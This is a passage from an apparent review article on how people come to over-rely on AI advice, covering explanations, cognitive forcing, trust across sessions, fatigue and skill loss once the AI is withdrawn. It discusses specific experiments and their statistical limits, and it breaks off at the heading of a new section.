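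A conversation could make checking easier by letting people ask about the point that puzzles them. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues tested this in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) with 42 people who predicted how many bicycles a rental service would hire out in an hour. Everyone saw a model's prediction and charts of how each factor, such as temperature or wind, contributed to it. Half could ask a chatbot about the charts, and the others had a fixed list of questions and answers. The researchers had trained the model on too little data so that it made visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in strong winds.

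After 16 practice cases with feedback, participants made new predictions without the chatbot or the list. They were off by about 99 rentals on average, compared with about 121 for the model, and the two groups did equally well. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate benefit, and participants made only modest use of the help. The study had no group without charts, so people may have beaten the model through common sense about the weather. Kruschel and colleagues present the results as preliminary and cite 2025 work by He and colleagues that links conversational explanations to overreliance.

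Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, let people change details of a case and watch the model's prediction change. This made the AI seem more useful but did not improve people's decisions. To explore why, the researchers asked which features people found important when predicting whether defendants would reoffend. People with the interactive version were more likely to name age and race and less likely to identify the features that mattered to the model. Being able to ask a model any question in conversation may likewise not help people who mainly ask about what they already believe.

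Conversation also gives an AI more chances to persuade. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI persuaded people 42% of the time in conversation and 17% of the time with a fixed hint. The experiment tested AI assistance in general, and a hint is not an explanation, but the result suggests that a chatbot's explanations could raise acceptance through the exchange itself, apart from anything the user learns about the answer.

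### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing changes the procedure instead of the explanation, for example by making users answer first or wait for the advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues use the cost-benefit account to suggest that accepting advice then takes more effort, which makes thinking about the case relatively more attractive.

The best-known test is a 2021 experiment on cognitive forcing by Buçinca and colleagues, which Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise. Participants accepted wrong advice less often with cognitive forcing than with ordinary explanations, but they also accepted right advice less often. They did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which may make cognitive forcing hard to introduce in a product people can choose not to use.

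Lower overreliance does not guarantee better decisions. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases with two possible answers, and people accept 90% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice. They will be right 80% of the time. If forcing lowers these rates to 85% and 45%, overreliance falls by a quarter, but accuracy also falls, to 79%. A hospital might still prefer the second outcome if the AI's errors were much more dangerous than the doctors' own.

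Forcing can also backfire, as it did in Spillner and colleagues' student dropout experiment, perhaps because the AI's errors followed no pattern. Forcing is more likely to help when the case or the explanation contains a clue to the error.

In 2025, De Jong and colleagues proposed partial explanations, which combine forcing with explanation, as a way to reduce overreliance. The system gives only part of its reasoning, and the user has to fill in the rest. The cost-benefit account doesn't clearly predict whether this will work. An incomplete explanation takes more effort to use, which ought to encourage people to skip it, but it also leaves them without a finished argument to accept. In the maze studies, one version of the highlighted path stopped where the AI had gone through a wall. People who saw it accepted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation. However, the path was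 incomplete only when the AI was wrong, so the gap itself revealed the error.

Who benefits may depend on how much people like mental effort. Psychologists measure this with a "need for cognition" questionnaire, which includes statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems." Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing helped people with high scores more. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no clear link between these scores and the effect of explanations in large mazes. In an exploratory analysis of medium mazes, they found that explanations made less difference to people with high scores. Perhaps forcing mainly helps people who are willing to do the extra work, while an explanation that saves work mainly helps those who would otherwise not check. If so, forcing does little for the people most inclined to accept advice unchecked, and an average over all users could hide this.

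### The limits of one session

A single session with random assignment can show whether an explanation changes people's next few dozen decisions, and whether the change comes from right or wrong advice. But it can't easily show a habit forming. A participant who judges 30 cases with an AI that is right 80% of the time encounters six errors, or about three in each half of the session. That is too few to learn almost anything about how one person changed between halves, or much about how a small group did. Berger and colleagues found that even among the ten papers with feedback, only three examined how people's use of the AI changed from case to case.

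Errors are also much more common in these experiments than with a good system in practice. If an AI were right 98% of the time, more than half of 30-case sessions would contain no errors. Researchers have to include more errors to measure overreliance, but this gives participants a reason to stay alert. By the formula above, raising the AI's accuracy from 80% to 98% cuts the effort worth putting into a check to a tenth. Overreliance could therefore be more common in practice than in an experiment with the same explanation, although higher stakes would tend to reduce it.

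Feedback also matters, because people can adjust their reliance within one session if they find out how good the advice was. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people who learned the right answers were persuaded in conversation by a helpful assistant 67% of the time and by an unhelpful one 21% of the time. Among people without feedback, the assistant's record made no difference. A radiologist may learn the true diagnosis weeks later or never, and in that case an experiment with immediate feedback would overstate how well users adjust at work.

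Longer use could change the effect of an explanation in either direction. With practice, a doctor may read a heat map faster and notice sooner when it looks wrong, so checking takes less effort. But a long run of right answers also raises the doctor's estimate of the AI's accuracy and makes checking seem less worthwhile. A single-session experiment can't show which effect will be stronger after a few months. It also can't show whether forcing becomes less effective as people get used to it, or how well they would decide if the AI were no longer there.

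## Experiments across trials, sessions and weeks

Some researchers study how reliance develops by recording trust and reliance after every case, and others by bringing the same people back days later. The AI stays available throughout, so these experiments don't show what people could still do alone. Most vary the AI's accuracy, and only a few vary its explanations.

Early evidence was thin. Akula, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *X-ToM*, built a system that answers questions about a blurred photograph by sharpening the relevant parts. They suspected that people could not understand it in a single session, so they had eight people use it over several sessions. After each one, they measured "reliance", which they defined as how accurately people predicted the system's output. Reliance rose significantly after two and a half to four and a half sessions, depending on which part of the system's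 reasoning they tested. But predicting the output is a proxy task. The study also had no comparison group, so people may have improved through practice alone.

### Estimating jail terms

Patricia Kahr and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology followed trust and reliance from case to case. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), participants estimated the jail term in 20 criminal cases, first alone and then with advice from an AI, so the researchers could measure how far the advice moved their estimates. The model's accuracy was high or low, and its explanations were human-like or more abstract. *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) added a replication and an analysis of how earlier cases affected later ones.

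Trust and reliance were higher with the more accurate model. Over the 20 cases, reliance did not decline, and trust rose significantly when the model was accurate. Human-like explanations increased reliance only when the model was accurate. The replication gave similar results.

It is hard to tell whether steady reliance is a good sign without knowing how much weight the advice deserved. If the person's errors and the AI's are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight to give the AI's estimate is

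w = σₕ² / (σₕ² + σₐ²)

where σₕ and σₐ are the typical sizes of the person's and the AI's errors. If both are typically off by 12 months, the person should move halfway towards the AI's estimate. If the AI is typically off by 24 months, the best weight is 0.2, and someone who still moves halfway will do slightly worse than without the AI (a typical error of 13.4 months instead of 12). The same flat line could therefore mean good judgement with one model and overreliance with another.

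Every group saw an explanation, so comparing explanation types can't show what would have happened without one. The comparison also measures the level of reliance rather than how it changed over time. If explanations gradually made people dependent, the gap between groups would have to widen as the cases went on.

Kahr and colleagues also found that people's trust in earlier rounds correlated with their trust in later ones, and that trust and reliance each predicted the other. There may be a feedback loop: following good advice raises trust, which leads people to follow more advice. But the correlations would also appear if some people were simply more trusting from the start, because they would score high in every round. A stricter test would measure whether someone who relied on the AI more than usual in one round then trusted it more than usual in the next.

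### Early and late errors

In a follow-up, *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond when a generally good AI makes a mistake. They had 208 people judge 14 legal cases before and after seeing the AI's advice, with an error either early or late in the series. Trust fell after errors at either point and quickly recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and also recovered. The researchers think people build up trust while a system performs well and then tolerate an occasional mistake.

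A careful learner would react less to a late error than to an early one, so tolerance of late errors doesn't by itself show complacency. Suppose someone starts with no opinion of the AI and estimates its accuracy as (k + 1)/(n + 2) after seeing k right answers in n cases. After two right answers the estimate is 75%, and an error lowers it to 60%. After ten right answers it is about 92%, and an error lowers it only to about 85%. The late error has about half the effect because the person has already seen more right answers.

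This learner assumes that the AI's accuracy is constant. If the AI gets worse, a long good record becomes misleading, and users should give recent cases more weight. An experiment with one isolated error can't show whether they do; it would need a run of errors after a long good period.

### Several sessions

Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, had people return to a system whose accuracy could change between sessions. Participants searched for student housing in the Dutch city of Delft in three sessions, two days apart. Each session had two searches, and in each search only one of 12 houses met all the requirements. Participants could look through the houses themselves or ask an AI to suggest one, and they could check the suggested house's details before submitting it. The AI was either right in both searches of a session or wrong in both,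 and the researchers randomly assigned people to the eight possible sequences of right and wrong sessions. The final analysis included 201 of the 255 people who started, but left out the trust ratings of 26 who never asked the AI for help.

Trust ratings fell significantly when a session with wrong advice followed one with right advice. People whose AI was wrong in the first session and right in the next two kept gaining trust through the third. When the quality of advice stayed the same from one session to the next, trust tended to keep moving in the same direction, but most of these changes weren't significant. Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that trust develops slowly, which describes these gradual changes better than the sharp drops when wrong advice followed right advice.

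They also conclude that first impressions matter. People whose only good session was the first reported more trust on average than those whose only good session was the last. Among people who had two good sessions, the order made no significant difference. But an early good session can raise the week's average more than a late one even if first impressions have no special effect. Suppose trust starts at 3, a good session adds 2 points, and half of the remaining boost disappears by each later session. The ratings would be 5, 4 and 3.5 if the good session came first, and 3, 3 and 5 if it came last, which gives averages of 4.2 and 3.7. Comparing how much trust rises or falls after each session would better test whether the first one counts for more.

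The behavioural data are more informative about overreliance. The table shows how often people submitted a wrong suggestion after asking for it. A cell contains two figures when two groups had the same history.

| Session with wrong advice | Advice in earlier sessions | Wrong suggestion submitted, first search | Wrong suggestion submitted, second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Wrong | 0%, 8% | 7%, 20% |
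| Second | Right | 30%, 41% | 32%, 44% |
| Third | Wrong, then wrong | 13% | 14% |
| Third | Wrong, then right | 6% | 6% |
| Third | Right, then wrong | 7% | 21% |
| Third | Right, then right | 11% | 11% |

In the second session, people who had previously received good advice were much more likely to accept a wrong suggestion. But in the third, people who had received good advice in both earlier sessions submitted only 11% of the wrong suggestions, when they should have done worst if good experience kept making people less careful. Perhaps they had become quicker at checking a house against the requirements. The percentages are rough, because each group had about 25 people and not all of them asked for help. Those who did ask may also have differed from those who didn't. The task was also unusually easy to check, as in the maze experiments, and it included no explanations.

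Over the week, each participant could receive six suggestions, fewer than a third of the number that people in the jail-term experiment saw in one series. Days and cases are different measures of experience. A habit of accepting advice might depend mainly on how many cases a person has seen, while forgetting might depend more on how many days have passed.

Kahr's dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (December 2025), includes a delivery-planning experiment with four sessions over two weeks and interviews with logistics professionals who had used an AI planner for years. The experiment varied the AI's performance, how the researchers presented it and how uncertain the task was. Kahr concludes from her studies as a whole that trust and reliance develop differently over time, and that first experiences can anchor behaviour and cause temporary overreliance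 or underreliance. She adds that it may not always be appropriate for trust to recover after errors.

### Showing uncertainty to gig drivers

In most of these experiments, little depended on the outcome. *Missing Pieces* (Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024) studied 51 drivers for platforms such as Uber and DoorDash, who used an AI tool on seven of 14 days. The drivers entered when they were available and either the most hours they wanted to work or the least they wanted to earn. The tool recommended hours and estimated their earnings, which they could compare with what they actually made.

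The researchers compared four ways of presenting the estimates. The first gave average earnings for the week and for each hour, and the second replaced the weekly figure with daily figures. The third added low and high estimates, taken from the 10th and 90th percentiles of earnings. The fourth showed the same range but described what an average driver following the schedule would earn instead of what "you" would earn.

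Chen and colleagues had expected ranges to reduce trust by making the tool's errors more visible, but ranges increased it. Drivers also trusted the tool more, and were more willing to rely on it, when they thought its estimates were accurate, so ranges may have increased trust by making the estimates seem more accurate. If a driver makes $500, a prediction of $600 looks wrong, but the result looks ordinary if the tool also gave a range of $450 to $800. If the future resembles the past, about 80% of results will fall within such a range, whereas a single figure will almost always be off by some amount.

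More detailed estimates and hedged wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when they didn't trust it much. This could cost them money if the schedules are poor. The study is still useful evidence that presentation can affect trust and reliance differently over repeated use, in a setting where the outcomes matter to users. However, the 51 drivers were split among four versions, so each version had only about 13 users, and interviews showed that their experiences with the tool varied widely.

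### Fatigue

If people accept more wrong advice towards the end of an experiment, they may just be tired. Many experiments on explanations give participants 20 to 50 similar cases in a row, which is unlike many real decisions. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023), Zhang, Tong and colleagues asked whether such long series could cause the overreliance that researchers blame on AI or its explanations.

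In one experiment, participants read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options. An AI suggested an answer, and about half of the participants also saw the words that had influenced it, highlighted using LIME. The biographies were in ten blocks of five, with one wrong suggestion in each block. Some participants did all ten blocks in one session, while the others did one block at a time on their phones, with at least an hour between blocks. If fatigue caused overreliance, overreliance should have increased much more during the long session than across the short ones.

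Overreliance increased during the long session by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points from the first block to the last. People also agreed with the AI more often and spent less time on each case. The short sessions did not prevent this. People in the short sessions were, if anything, more overreliant, although an analysis using one average per participant found no significant difference. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that the short ones were also tiring. They could not say whether overreliance grew because of the study design or because people generally come to trust an AI over time, whether or not that trust is warranted.

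In the short sessions, overreliance rose among people who saw highlighted words as explanations and fell slightly among those who didn't. According to the fitted trends, the two groups started about 2 percentage points apart, at 58% and 56%, and ended about 20 points apart, at 71% and 51%. The difference in trends was statistically significant (p = 0.003), as would be expected if explanations gradually make people less careful. But it did not appear in the long session. The researchers also added this comparison because the data suggested it, which makes a chance finding more likely.

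The study also had only 47 people with usable data, about 12 per condition, and each person saw one wrong suggestion per block. With 12 people and a true rate of 50%, chance alone would typically move a block's result by about 14 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues advise caution because the sample was small. A larger study with the same design would be worthwhile, since few experiments have tested whether explanations change the trend.

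The experiment also shows why trial number is a poor stand-in for time at work. Participants took about 23 minutes. By the fiftieth case they had seen more of the AI, but they had also practised the task, perhaps become bored, and were nearly finished. A doctor's fiftieth case might come on the third day, after two nights' sleep and several conversations with colleagues. A rising curve over 50 trials is a reason to run a longer study, but the slope can't be extended to months of use. Extending the trend in the long session would put overreliance above 100%, which is impossible, before the fortieth block.

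### Whether prompts to reflect wear off

Long use might also weaken the remedies for overreliance. Cognitive forcing works, when it does, by interrupting the user. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) asks whether people habituate to the interruption, responding to it less as it recurs. For example, a doctor who has to give a reason before seeing the AI's advice may write a real one in the first week but enter the same stock phrase every time by the tenth. De Jong points to research on computer security warnings, which people learn to dismiss automatically when they see them often.

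No published experiment seems to have tracked the effects of cognitive forcing prompts over several sessions, and research still mostly measures immediate effects. For example, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared people's ratings of an AI's plan just before and just after a prompt to see whether they revised their assessment.

Participants in the jail-term experiments had to answer every case before seeing the advice, which is a common form of forcing. Their reliance on the advice stayed steady across 20 cases, so there is no obvious sign that answering first became less effective. But no participants saw the advice immediately, so it is unclear whether answering first had any effect at all. In the student dropout experiment by Spillner and colleagues, answering first made people accept more wrong advice.

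Evidence from other kinds of tool is mixed. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026) tested AI simulations of users' future selves as motivation for exercise, and users reported getting used to them over time. *Stop Writing for Me* (2026) describes a tool that asked people questions about a character they were to act and left the writing to them. After losing access to it, participants reported that they still tended to recall its questions or ask themselves similar ones, with an average rating of 4.87 on a seven-point scale. That is only modestly above the midpoint, and people may overestimate how often they question themselves. Still, the result suggests that users could stop needing a prompt because they have adopted the habit of questioning themselves.

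Habituation and a new habit of reflection could look the same in a log, because in both cases people would spend less and less time on the prompt. To distinguish them, researchers could occasionally omit the prompt and include a wrong suggestion of known difficulty. People who have adopted the habit would still catch the error, while people who have stopped paying attention would miss it with or without the prompt. De Jong raises another possibility, that people reflect only when the system asks them to. Even after months of use, they would catch the error only with the prompt, which would mean they had come to depend on it.

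If habituation is the problem, varying the prompt might help. De Jong cites a 2015 brain-imaging study by Anderson and colleagues in which participants habituated less to warnings that changed in appearance. Another option is to ask for reflection only in doubtful cases, which would make prompts rarer but requires an AI that can identify its doubtful answers.

### Separating learning, fatigue and dependence

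Measuring how behaviour changes over time rarely shows why it changes. *PAIR* (2026) followed people who talked to an AI companion about their feelings over 14 days. Their descriptions got about 3% shorter each day, while they used the system about as often as before. Some had learned to say what they needed in fewer words, but one participant shared less because the advice had become repetitive. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people agreed with an AI more and questioned it less over a month. They might have become dependent on it or learned what it was good at.

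People may come to rely more on AI advice for at least three reasons. They may have learned that the AI is usually right, and relying on it more can then be sensible, even if they also accept more of its errors. They may be tired and accept advice to save effort. Or they may have become dependent and accept advice out of habit or because they find the task harder to do alone. Each cause would lead to different results when researchers change the conditions.

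| Change in conditions | Learning about the AI | Fatigue | Growing dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day's rest | Reliance stays high | Reliance drops back | Reliance stays high |
| Less accurate AI, with feedback | Reliance rises less or falls | Reliance still rises | Reliance still rises |
| Occasional cases without the AI | Performance stays the same | Performance drops late in a session and recovers after rest | Performance may worsen from session to session |

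A rest between sessions distinguishes fatigue from the other two causes of rising overreliance. If overreliance climbs within each session but returns to its starting level the next morning, fatigue caused the rise. This test requires restful breaks, and those between the short sessions in Zhang and colleagues' experiment probably weren't restful enough. Time per case is a weaker test of fatigue because people also speed up as they get better at a task.

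Varying the AI's accuracy separates learning from dependence, if people can find out how good the advice is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* used this approach over five conversations, with assistants that were always right, always wrong or right half the time. Even the people who learned from feedback to tell good assistants from bad relied heavily on them from the start. Their reliance fell only when they saw errors, and it did not gradually rise with the good assistants. A researcher who tested only the accurate assistant could have mistaken this initial trust for learned trust.

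Dependence is the hardest of the three to establish. Someone who learned long ago that an AI was excellent will be slow to react when it gets worse, as follows from the accuracy formula above, and this can look like habit. Researchers could calculate how quickly a careful learner would adjust and test whether people adjust more slowly. Cases where people work without the AI are more informative, but they must be rare enough that they don't train people to work alone.

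To find out what explanations contribute, researchers need to estimate how the gap between users with and without them changes:

change in gap = (Eₗ − Nₗ) − (Eₑ − Nₑ)

Here E and N are the shares of wrong advice that people accept with and without explanations, and the subscripts l and e stand for late and early. In the fitted trends from the short sessions, the expression equals (71 − 51) − (58 − 56), or 18 percentage points. The groups can differ significantly at the end but not at the start even when the gap between them has hardly changed, so that pattern isn't enough to show a change. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) makes a related criticism of a study of AI dialogues that corrected misconceptions about psychology. The study followed people for two months but did not estimate how much the dialogue's advantage over each alternative had changed, or how uncertain that change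 was.

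## Experiments that take the AI away

While an AI is available, a skilled user and one who would struggle alone can get almost the same results. Suppose people follow the AI in a share A of cases, decide for themselves in the rest, and can't tell which advice is wrong. If the AI is right with probability p and the person with probability s, their assisted accuracy is

A × p + (1 − A) × s

If an AI is right 90% of the time and users follow it in 90% of cases, a user who is 80% accurate alone gets 89% of cases right, and a user who is 60% accurate alone gets 87%. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 4,000 decisions from each kind of user to detect that difference reliably, but only about 80 from each if they took the AI away.

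In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave people logic puzzles in three phases and let two thirds of them ask an AI for help in the middle phase. The researchers used results from that phase to predict how well people would do alone afterwards. The predictions were too high for people who had asked for help and too low for those who had not.

A drop in accuracy when the AI is taken away doesn't show that people have lost a skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) describes an experiment in which one group judged 88.6% of health claims correctly while they could see an AI's verdicts, and 69.2% shortly afterwards without them. These people may have been as good at judging claims as before, but no longer had the AI's answers. To find out whether using an AI changes people, researchers have to compare groups that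 practised in different ways and then all worked without it. Trattner calls the difference between such groups the Epistemic Transfer Effect, and the immediate benefit of having the tool the Tool-Removal Cost.

To isolate the effect of explanations, an experiment must have all participants practise with the same AI and vary only the explanations. But most of the recent alarm about lost skills comes from experiments that varied access to AI.

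### Learning from explanations

Many explanations contain facts that would help a user with the next case. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested whether people learn these facts. Across its three experiments, 740 participants saw pairs of meals and judged which had more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. There were 24 questions, three for each of eight facts, such as that avocados are high in fat. The first question on a fact tested what the person already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third tested what the person had learned.

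Everyone received three forms of help, each for different facts. For some facts, they learned only whether their answer was right. For others, they also read an explanation after answering. For the rest, they had help from a simulated AI that was always right, and the researchers changed the form of this help from one experiment to the next. They measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that people achieved:

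c = (after − before) / (1 − before)

Someone who goes from 50% right to 67% scores 0.34, because 17 points is about a third of the 50 points available. (If accuracy falls, the formula divides the loss by the starting level instead.)

| Help from the AI | Improvement while helped | Learning from the AI | Learning from "right" or "wrong" | Learning from "right" or "wrong" plus explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
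| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| The same, after a first answer | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

People learned from a sentence about avocados when they read it after answering. When the same sentence came with a recommendation, they learned no more than if they had never seen it. Making people answer before they saw the AI's advice, known as cognitive forcing, didn't help either. People did learn when the AI gave only the explanation, for example that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates, and left them to work out which meal that favoured. They also did well on the immediate question, so withholding the recommendation doesn't seem to have hurt their performance in this task.

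Gajos and Mamykina did not compare these forms of AI help within one experiment. Most people in the first experiment were volunteers and most in the third were paid workers, but a replication of the third with at least 270 volunteers gave the same results, so the difference in samples probably doesn't explain the different results. The layout might, because green arrows pointed to the explanation when there was no recommendation and to the recommended answer when there was one. People who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from the explanations alone than others did (0.39 against 0.26).

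Gajos and Mamykina took the idea from research on navigation. Dey and colleagues had compared two navigation aids. Both showed people their position on a map, and one also had arrows for each turn. People found their way equally well with both, but they learned more about their surroundings without the arrows.

Buçinca and colleagues showed that people can also learn from an explanation that comes with a recommendation, at least when it addresses a mistake they were likely to make. In their experiment, 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for invented people, such as Natalie, who is 62 and inactive and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. With a one-sided explanation, participants read every reason for the AI's choice of pilates, including that it is low-intensity and often done indoors in groups. With a contrastive explanation, they read that many people would choose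 resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility. The researchers predicted what people would choose using a simple model of other laypeople's answers.

Working alone, participants chose exercises for five people. They then chose for 14 with the help their group received, and for five more without it. The AI was right in ten of the 14 assisted cases. The final scores below adjust for how well participants did at the start.

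| Help in the middle 14 cases | Wrong suggestions followed | Later choices right, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a likely human choice | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own first choice | 59% | 43% |

The gap between 47% and 39% was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but it amounts to only 0.4 more correct answers out of five. While the AI was available, the two groups were about equally accurate (56% and 58%) and equally overreliant, so a study that ended there would have found no reason to prefer either explanation.

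People who saw explanations contrasting the AI's suggestion with their own answer did not do significantly better than those who saw one-sided explanations, although the contrast should have worked best because it addressed their actual mistake. They also felt less competent than every other group that had the AI's help. Across all the groups with AI help, how competent people felt did not correlate with how much they learned.

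The comparison with people who had no AI is less reliable. The researchers excluded people who scored below 20%, but only from the groups with AI help. That left more weak performers in the group without AI and may have made the AI look better for learning than it was.

Repetition may be one reason people learned from explained recommendations about exercise but not about meals. In the meal experiments, people saw each fact once with the AI's help, whereas the same few considerations about intensity, goals and preferences came up in all 14 exercise cases. The content of explanations matters too, since people in the pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues learned more from usable reasons than from empty ones.

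People can also learn the wrong things from explanations. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) studied 160 people who classified buildings by architectural style with an AI that explained its advice in text. Some of its correct advice came with incorrect explanations. People who saw these explanations did worse both with the AI and when they later worked alone, because they had picked up faulty reasoning. In a hypothetical case, an AI might correctly label a cathedral Gothic but give its round arches as the reason. A user who accepts this reason would then wrongly label other round-arched buildings Gothic.

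Baer and colleagues caution that when wrong explanations lower people's accuracy with an AI, the cause may be a change in trust or reliance, not in understanding. That is a fair objection to results from the assisted phase, but it is harder to apply to the later test, where people had no advice to trust. The finding also shows that ordinary accuracy tests can miss a problem, because an AI could be right every time and still teach its users bad rules.

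### Varying access to the AI

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of withdrawal experiments, which recruited 1,222 people. In the first experiment, participants solved 12 problems with fractions, and some had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given GPT-5 the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. People who had used the sidebar for those 10 to 15 minutes solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for the control group. They also skipped more of them (20% against 11%).

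This gap is probably too large. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could pass this test by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people without the AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. The final comparison therefore left out the weakest members of the control group but kept those of the AI group.

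The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by screening everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared. It also gave the control group a sidebar with solutions they had already seen, so that both groups lost something before the test. The AI group then solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77% (p = 0.019), which is about one extra unsolved problem for every five or six people. The difference in skipping was no longer significant. The gap was larger in a third experiment, where 201 people answered reading comprehension questions. The AI group got 76% right and the control group 89%.

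Liu and colleagues also asked people in the second experiment how they had used the AI. The 61% who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. This doesn't establish that hints are harmless, because people who asked for hints may have been better than average to begin with, and the hints may have done them some harm. People who said they hadn't used the AI at all solved 89%, even though their experience had been much the same as the control group's. They were presumably more able or more motivated from the start, a difference that didn't show up in their answers to three easy screening problems.

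The AI group may have lost skill, practice or motivation. Liu and colleagues suggest that getting instant answers makes unaided work feel harder afterwards and denies people the chance to discover what they can do. Participants' pay didn't depend on getting answers right, so they lost no money by giving up. If motivation is the main cause, the effect might be smaller in a job where mistakes have consequences.

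In the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, 124 participants put six objects in order using five clues. Each solved puzzle earned one point, worth about 15 cents in the first two phases. In the 20-minute middle phase, one group had no AI. The others could pay either 0.1 or 0.18 points per request to have the AI reveal one object's position. The AI was always right and gave no reasons.

All three groups got faster and better. The number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 without the AI, by 1.66 with expensive help and by 1.32 with cheap help. Wu and colleagues report the difference between no help and cheap help as significant, but they used a one-sided test with a threshold of 10%. In an ordinary two-sided test, p would be about 0.2. The clearest difference was in speed. In the final phase, people who had received cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92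 for those who had received none, and were just as accurate.

Varying the price of help was perhaps too weak an intervention, since the two prices differed by about a cent and 40% of those who could ask for help never did. Wu and colleagues also found that people improved more if they had spent more of the middle phase working alone before asking, while the number of requests made no difference. This fits the idea that the effect of help depends on whether it replaces thinking, but people chose how long to think first, so the relationship may not be causal.

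Programmers may also learn less with AI help. In an experiment published in 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had programmers work with an unfamiliar software library and randomly gave some of them access to an AI. As Trattner and Wu and colleagues summarise it, those with access had a weaker grasp of the library's concepts and of how to read and debug code that used it. Some ways of using the AI seemed to preserve learning, but again the programmers had chosen these themselves.

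Trattner also describes a 2024 experiment in which Karny and colleagues found no decline in performance after the AI's help ended. The AI had helped people with a task that required a series of decisions in a changing situation. The researchers also found no sign that people had learned from the help. These results don't rule out a small effect in either direction.

The results differ partly because the comparison groups differ. People who worked alone on fractions and logic puzzles learned a good deal because they saw correct solutions as they went along, and anyone who let the AI do the work missed some of that practice. In the exercise experiment, people who worked alone got about 30% of the middle cases right and 32% of the later ones, so there was almost no learning for the AI to displace. An AI's effect on learning depends on what its users would otherwise have been doing. Most of these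 experiments therefore show that people learned less than they could have, not that they lost a skill they had already mastered. Losing a skill is the main risk for a radiologist with twenty years' experience, but the participants were mostly laypeople recruited online.

### A month of conversations about news

Anku Rani and colleagues at MIT repeated the withdrawal test over four weeks in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*. Participants attended three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, they judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with an AI for up to nine rounds and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items alone. The AI searched the web and argued for the right answer with evidence, so its replies were persuasive explanations.

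During the conversations, accuracy on the items discussed rose by about 21 percentage points on average, and people who started with a wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations. But when people judged new items alone afterward, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Almost all of the drop came from people mistaking fake items for real ones.

Accuracy at the start of each session fell less, by 6.8 points between week 0 and week 4. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7, so it may not have changed at all. The researchers infer that the larger fall after the conversations came partly from short-lived dependence or tiredness, from which people recovered between sessions. The evidence that the two trends differ is weak. Accuracy fell by an estimated 7.7 points every two weeks after the conversations and 3.5 points at the start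 of sessions, each with a standard error of 2.2 points. If the two estimates are independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 18% of the time.

The study also had no group that judged news for a month without the AI. Such a group might have declined just as much, through boredom or because the later items were harder. Of the 105 people who started, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks, which left 67. Each judged only four new items per session after the conversations.

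The researchers had also tested the AI on 55 news items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong. The 21-point gain is therefore a best case, because the AI might have led people to change correct answers on those six items. Removing them also means the study can't measure overreliance.

If the items were about equally hard throughout, the study suggests that three sessions of persuasive, well-evidenced conversation did not make people noticeably better at spotting fake news for themselves. Many of them thought they had improved. The researchers classed 18 of the 67 participants as having started out sceptical and gained confidence in the AI, including one who said in week 4 that it had taught them to cross-check sources. The study can't show that the AI caused the decline in unassisted accuracy.

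In an exploratory analysis, Rani and colleagues looked for features of the conversations that correlated with people's results on fake items. When the AI asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse during the conversation (a correlation of −0.18) and better alone afterwards (0.29). This resembles the result for explanations without recommendations in the meal experiments. But the researchers had a language model sort the conversations into 21 categories, and with that many tests, the barely significant correlation of 0.29 (p = 0.047) could easily be due to chance.

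### Testing people after a delay

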